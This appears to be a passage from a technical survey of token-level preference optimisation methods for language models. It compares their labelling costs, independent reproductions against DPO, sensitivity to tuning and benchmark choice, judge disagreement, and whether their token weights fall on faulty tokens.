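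People and models can also share the work. Almaghout and colleagues cite one study in which AI assistance reduced the annotation budget by 24%, partly by filtering out text without errors, and another in which correcting a model's marks cut annotation time by up to 12%. In the *Skywork-Reward-V2* project, which used whole-response labels, filtering data with language models alone raised a reward model's average score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. A budget example in Liu and colleagues' paper assumes that a human label costs $0.50 and a label from models that see similar human-labelled examples costs $0.05.

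### Computation in place of judgement

Where a computer can check the final answer, a model can label text without a judge. As in pivotal token search, it continues many times from a given point and counts how often it succeeds. *Athena* (2025) notes that sampling $T$ continuations from each of a solution's $K$ steps requires generating $T \times K$ solutions. With 64 continuations after each token, a pair with 550 tokens in total needs 35,200 continuations. If each continuation ends where the original response did, the model has to write about 4.9 million tokens to label the pair. Even the worked example, with 13 tokens, needs 832 continuations.

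The resulting labels are still imprecise. With 64 continuations and a true success rate of 0.5, the standard error is about 0.06. If the rate stayed at 0.5 throughout both responses, so that no token mattered, two neighbouring estimates would still differ by at least 0.2 between 2% and 3% of the time. A search through 550 tokens with that threshold would wrongly flag a dozen or more.

Labelling steps instead of tokens takes far fewer continuations. If each response has ten steps, a pair needs 1,280. In *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026), human reviewers checked 450 step labels for a system that writes software tests and changed 46, or about 10%. They might have disagreed more often if they had labelled the steps from scratch instead of correcting existing labels.

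A cheaper method takes an existing reward model's score for a whole response and spreads it over the tokens. Attention-based credit, a 2024 method, divides the score in proportion to the attention each token receives when the reward model computes that score. Suppose the rejected response scores −2, and "Sydney" receives 40% of the attention while the other seven tokens share the rest equally. "Sydney" then gets −0.8 and each of the others about −0.17. Since attention is never negative, every share has the same sign as the total. The harmless "city" therefore gets a penalty, and even a true statement in a negatively scored response can't receive a positive share.

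RED, a reward redistribution method also from 2024, uses the change in the score as the response grows. If $R$ is the reward model's score, the token at position $t$ receives

$$\hat r_t = R(x, y_{\le t}) - R(x, y_{<t}).$$

If the reward model's score stays at 0 through "the city of" and falls to −2 at "Sydney", that word receives the whole penalty. Tokens within one response can also receive positive or negative credit. But reward models are usually trained on complete responses, so their scores for unfinished text may be unreliable.

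Both methods can obtain all their values from one pass of the reward model over each response, so they need about as much computation as AttentionPO's two forward passes per pair and far less than 35,200 continuations. They were designed for reinforcement learning, where spreading the score in this way is a form of reward shaping that makes learning easier without changing the best policy. If the values become token weights in DPO, the best policy is no longer guaranteed to stay the same, because the weights change the margin.

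Wu, Hu and colleagues tested a similar idea on toxic language, scoring sentences instead of tokens. After each sentence, they rewarded a GPT-2 model for any fall in a toxicity classifier's score and penalised it for any rise. For each prompt, they recorded the score of the most toxic of four outputs. These scores averaged 0.192 before training, 0.130 after training with one score per response and 0.081 after training with a score per sentence. Scoring each sentence needed no new human labels, only more calls to the classifier. Toxicity suits this approach because an insult is recognisable in unfinished text, whereas the accuracy of a text that begins "The capital is the city" can't be judged until the city is named.

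## How token-level methods score when other groups test them

Researchers who introduce a token-level method usually show that it beats DPO. Later researchers use that method as a baseline for their own, which provides a second comparison with DPO. They may tune the baselines less carefully than their own method. But because DPO is also a baseline, the gap between DPO and the older token-level method should be less biased than the gap between either of them and the new method.

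The table gives these gaps in points. "Average" means average accuracy on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and, for Olmo 3, code. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are win rates corrected for length. Some of the UltraFeedback datasets keep the original prompts but use new responses. TI-DPO, a 2026 method, weights a token by its position and by how strongly the model's output depends on it.

| Tested by | Model | Preference data | Benchmark | DPO | Gap to DPO |
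|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | Mistral 7B | UltraFeedback | Average of 6 | 59.3 | TDPO −0.9, TIS-DPO +0.4 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | UltraFeedback | Average of 6 | 66.2 | TDPO +1.7, TIS-DPO +0.6 |
| Dutulescu and colleagues | Olmo 3 7B | Olmo 3's own data | Average of 11 | 41.0 | TIS-DPO +0.3, TI-DPO −0.1, AAO −0.5 |
| *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* | Llama 3 8B, base | UltraFeedback | AlpacaEval 2 | 21.9 | TDPO −11.2, TI-DPO −13.6, OTPO +0.5 |
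| *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* | Llama 3 8B, instruct | UltraFeedback | AlpacaEval 2 | 49.0 | TDPO −12.0, TI-DPO −14.0, OTPO +3.2 |
| Li and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, instruct | UltraFeedback | AlpacaEval 2 | 48.1 | SamPO +4.0, LD-DPO +4.0 |
| Li and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, instruct | HelpSteer2 | AlpacaEval 2 | 27.9 | SamPO −1.0, LD-DPO +0.6 |
| Li and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B, instruct | UltraFeedback | AlpacaEval 2 | 26.0 | SamPO −1.9, LD-DPO +0.5 |
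| Li and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B, instruct | HelpSteer2 | AlpacaEval 2 | 20.0 | SamPO −1.4, LD-DPO +0.3 |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5 3B, instruct | HelpSteer2 | AlpacaEval 2 | 16.9 | SamPO +1.3, LD-DPO +0.4 |
| Li and colleagues | Mistral 7B, instruct | HelpSteer2 | AlpacaEval 2 | 27.3 | SamPO +0.1, LD-DPO +1.0 |

TDPO has the least consistent record, with a higher average than DPO on Llama and a lower one on Mistral. Nguyen and colleagues give a standard error for each of their six tests but none for the average. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference between the two methods' averages is about 0.65 points on both models, so TDPO's lead on Llama is probably real, while its deficit on Mistral could be chance. The deficit comes from school mathematics, where TDPO scored 28.7% and DPO 34.9%. TDPO was slightly ahead on the other five tests together. The standard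 errors account for the limited number of test questions but not for variation between training runs.

TDPO's gain in variety did not reappear either. Its developers had measured much higher entropy in its responses than in DPO's. On 100 UltraFeedback prompts, Nguyen and colleagues found that TDPO's responses, like DPO's, had lower entropy than the supervised model's and repeated one another more. TIS-DPO's responses were the least varied.

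TIS-DPO beat DPO in all three tests of average accuracy, but no single lead is clearly larger than its error. Neither set of tests measures safety, where TIS-DPO's developers reported their largest gains, so these small leads don't contradict those gains.

AAO's deficit of 0.5 points is nearly three times its standard error, again assuming independent errors. However, Dutulescu and colleagues tested a simplified version of AAO, with fixed thresholds instead of ones learned during training.

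The later test partly reproduced OTPO's advantage. On the Llama instruct model, OTPO's developers found a lead of 5.2 points with UltraFeedback, and the later test found 3.2 with a similar dataset. On the base model, the lead of 0.5 points is well within the 95% intervals of about 1.6 to 1.8 points on each score. The pattern is reversed on Arena-Hard, where OTPO scored 7.3 points above DPO on the base model and 2.8 below it on the instruct model. The intervals come from evaluating the same trained models three times, so they leave out variation between training runs.

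LD-DPO beat DPO in all six of its comparisons, five times by a point or less. SamPO beat DPO on some models and lost to it on others, and on Llama 3 8B the result depended on the training data. Li and colleagues give no error estimates for these gaps. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 questions, so a simple win rate of 27% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, which is larger than most of the gaps.

### Tuning

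The gaps of 11 to 14 points for TDPO and TI-DPO look like the result of failed training runs, because neither method changed the model much. The Llama base model won 8.6% of AlpacaEval 2 comparisons before preference training, 10.7% after TDPO and 8.3% after TI-DPO. Its Arena-Hard answers averaged 1,254 tokens before training, 1,233 after TDPO and 1,238 after TI-DPO, compared with 921 after DPO.

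The researchers tried to tune both methods, testing two values of $\beta$ for each. For TI-DPO, they also tested three learning rates and several number formats, because the format in the original code worked much worse. For DPO, they used an existing model from the SimPO project, whose developers had searched for good settings separately. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* also reports that, among the instruct models, TDPO's answers contained more false statements than DPO's on mathematics and coding questions. TI-DPO's answers were less thorough. The cause of these differences is unknown.

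Using the same settings for every method may be unfair. A token's weight multiplies $\beta$, so a weighted loss may need a different $\beta$ from plain DPO. Nguyen and colleagues used one learning rate and one $\beta$ for DPO, TDPO and TIS-DPO. Li and colleagues tuned both settings for DPO, then reused the values for SamPO and LD-DPO, a choice that favours DPO.

Settings can matter more than the choice of method. Lowering $\beta$ raised GAW-PO's average by almost six points, whereas the eight preference methods that Dutulescu and colleagues compared at the original settings all scored between 40.3 and 42.0. A ranking at one value of $\beta$ is therefore weak evidence of which method would score highest if each used its best value.

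### Response length and choice of benchmark

Correcting win rates for length can change which method wins. With Llama 3 8B trained on HelpSteer2, the length penalty of Park and colleagues made answers about 15% shorter than DPO's. Li and colleagues measured a corrected win rate of 28.2% for the penalty and 27.9% for DPO. Without the correction, the penalty's win rate was 22.5% and DPO's was 27.5%. SamPO's four-point lead on UltraFeedback also becomes a five-point deficit without the correction.

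The methods that did best on AlpacaEval 2 also lost ground in mathematics. These are the scores of the Llama 3 8B instruct model after training on UltraFeedback:

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 22.9% | 75.6% |
| DPO | 48.1% | 75.0% |
| SamPO | 52.2% | 70.4% |
| LD-DPO | 52.1% | 71.7% |
| OTPO | 53.4% | 70.5% |

With HelpSteer2, which contains more reasoning questions, all four methods stayed within half a point of the original mathematics score. Reporting only one of these columns would give a misleading picture of the UltraFeedback results.

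### Judges

Two language models can rank the same methods differently. In the HH test by Nguyen and colleagues, the two judges gave the baselines these win rates against the dataset's chosen answers:

| Training | DeepSeek-V3 as judge | Llama 3 70B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 86.5% | 91.5% |
| DPO | 87.5% | 86.2% |
| TDPO | 90.5% | 90.3% |
| TIS-DPO | 88.0% | 92.3% |

TIS-DPO leads DPO by half a point with one judge and by six points with the other. The supervised model scores slightly below DPO with the first judge and five points above it with the second. The two judges agreed on 90% of individual comparisons, but high agreement is easy to reach when nearly every answer wins. Both rank TBPO first and disagree only on the order of the baselines.

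Human judgements differ more from the automatic scores. Li and colleagues asked two people from their own institution to compare trained Llama models with the original model on 50 questions. DPO had more than doubled the original model's win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2, but the two people preferred the DPO model's answers to the original's only 46% and 50% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. The figures were 48% and 46% for SamPO, 56% and 48% for LD-DPO, and 62% and 64% for OTPO.

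With 50 questions, each percentage has a standard error of up to 7 points, and the two people's choices had a correlation of only 0.37. Each person had only two minutes per response, which may have favoured answers that were quick to read. The test is too small to rank the methods, but their choices give no sign of the improvement that the automatic judge's scores showed for the DPO model.

### Model size and computation

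All the models in these comparisons have between 3 and 8 billion parameters. The results vary even within that range, so they are a poor guide to much larger models.

Plain DPO also used less computation than some of its rivals. On the same hardware, Nguyen and colleagues needed 1 hour 52 minutes for DPO, 2 hours 29 minutes for TDPO and 5 hours 40 minutes for TIS-DPO with its two extra models. A developer could run DPO three times with different values of $\beta$ in the time of one TIS-DPO run. Given how much $\beta$ can matter, trying three values might raise DPO's score by more than TIS-DPO's lead of 0.3 to 0.6 points. Neither study that tested TIS-DPO gave DPO this extra computation.

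### Token weights and known errors

Benchmark scores cannot show whether a method weights the right tokens, because weights can also raise scores by balancing length or softening the penalty on rejected responses. A direct test needs responses with known faults. One simple measure is the share of a rejected response's total weight that falls on the faulty tokens.

In the worked example, the only faulty token is "Sydney". Equal weighting gives it 12.5% of the total weight. With the illustrative log-ratios and distances used earlier, OTPO gives it 11%, TIS-DPO 18% and TD-DPO 20%. A test on real data could use the spans that annotators marked for CH-Wang and colleagues, although low agreement between annotators would limit the score any method could reach.

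Dutulescu and colleagues offer a small version of this test, listing the errors in three rejected responses and showing GAW-PO's weight for each token. One response puts its answer inside code-block markers, although the prompt asked for only the answer. The opening marker has a high weight there but a low weight in another response, whose prompt had no such rule. In a chemistry answer, "acid" has a low weight where it is correct and a high weight where it is wrong.

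GAW-PO takes some account of context. But it gives low weights to the closing marker and to the later tokens of wrong words, so it would miss part of each marked span. Dutulescu and colleagues defend this by arguing that the later tokens follow naturally from the first. Three examples are too few to estimate an error rate, and so are the planted errors in *From r to Q*.

Li and colleagues checked OTPO's weights against ArmoRM, which is a relevant comparison because this reward model had picked the chosen and rejected responses for their training data. They replaced one token at a time with a blank and measured how far ArmoRM's score fell. These drops had a correlation of 0.76 with OTPO's weights, and they illustrate this with the chosen response about Paris. However, both measures emphasise the direct answer, which the rejected response also gives, so it doesn't explain why the chosen response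 was better. The illustration also uses a chosen response, so it does not show whether OTPO finds the errors in rejected ones.

The same analysis suggests that different methods give more weight to different tokens. OTPO's weights matched ArmoRM's attention most closely in the middle layers, but AttentionPO performed worst when it used attention from the middle layers of another Llama model.

In *PORT*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) weight tokens to limit the damage from wrong preference labels, which they create by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in some pairs. They know which pairs are wrong, but not which tokens are faulty, because a swap affects whole responses. A method could therefore cope well with swapped labels and still put its weight on harmless words.

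### Use in published training recipes

Olmo 3's developers trained its Instruct version with a DPO stage, and Dutulescu and colleagues reused most of its data and several of its settings. Tulu 3 and Limite 1B average the log-ratios over each response, which gives every token in a response the same weight. Phi-4 comes closest to a token-level recipe, but its developers put the token-level information into the training pairs and then used ordinary DPO.
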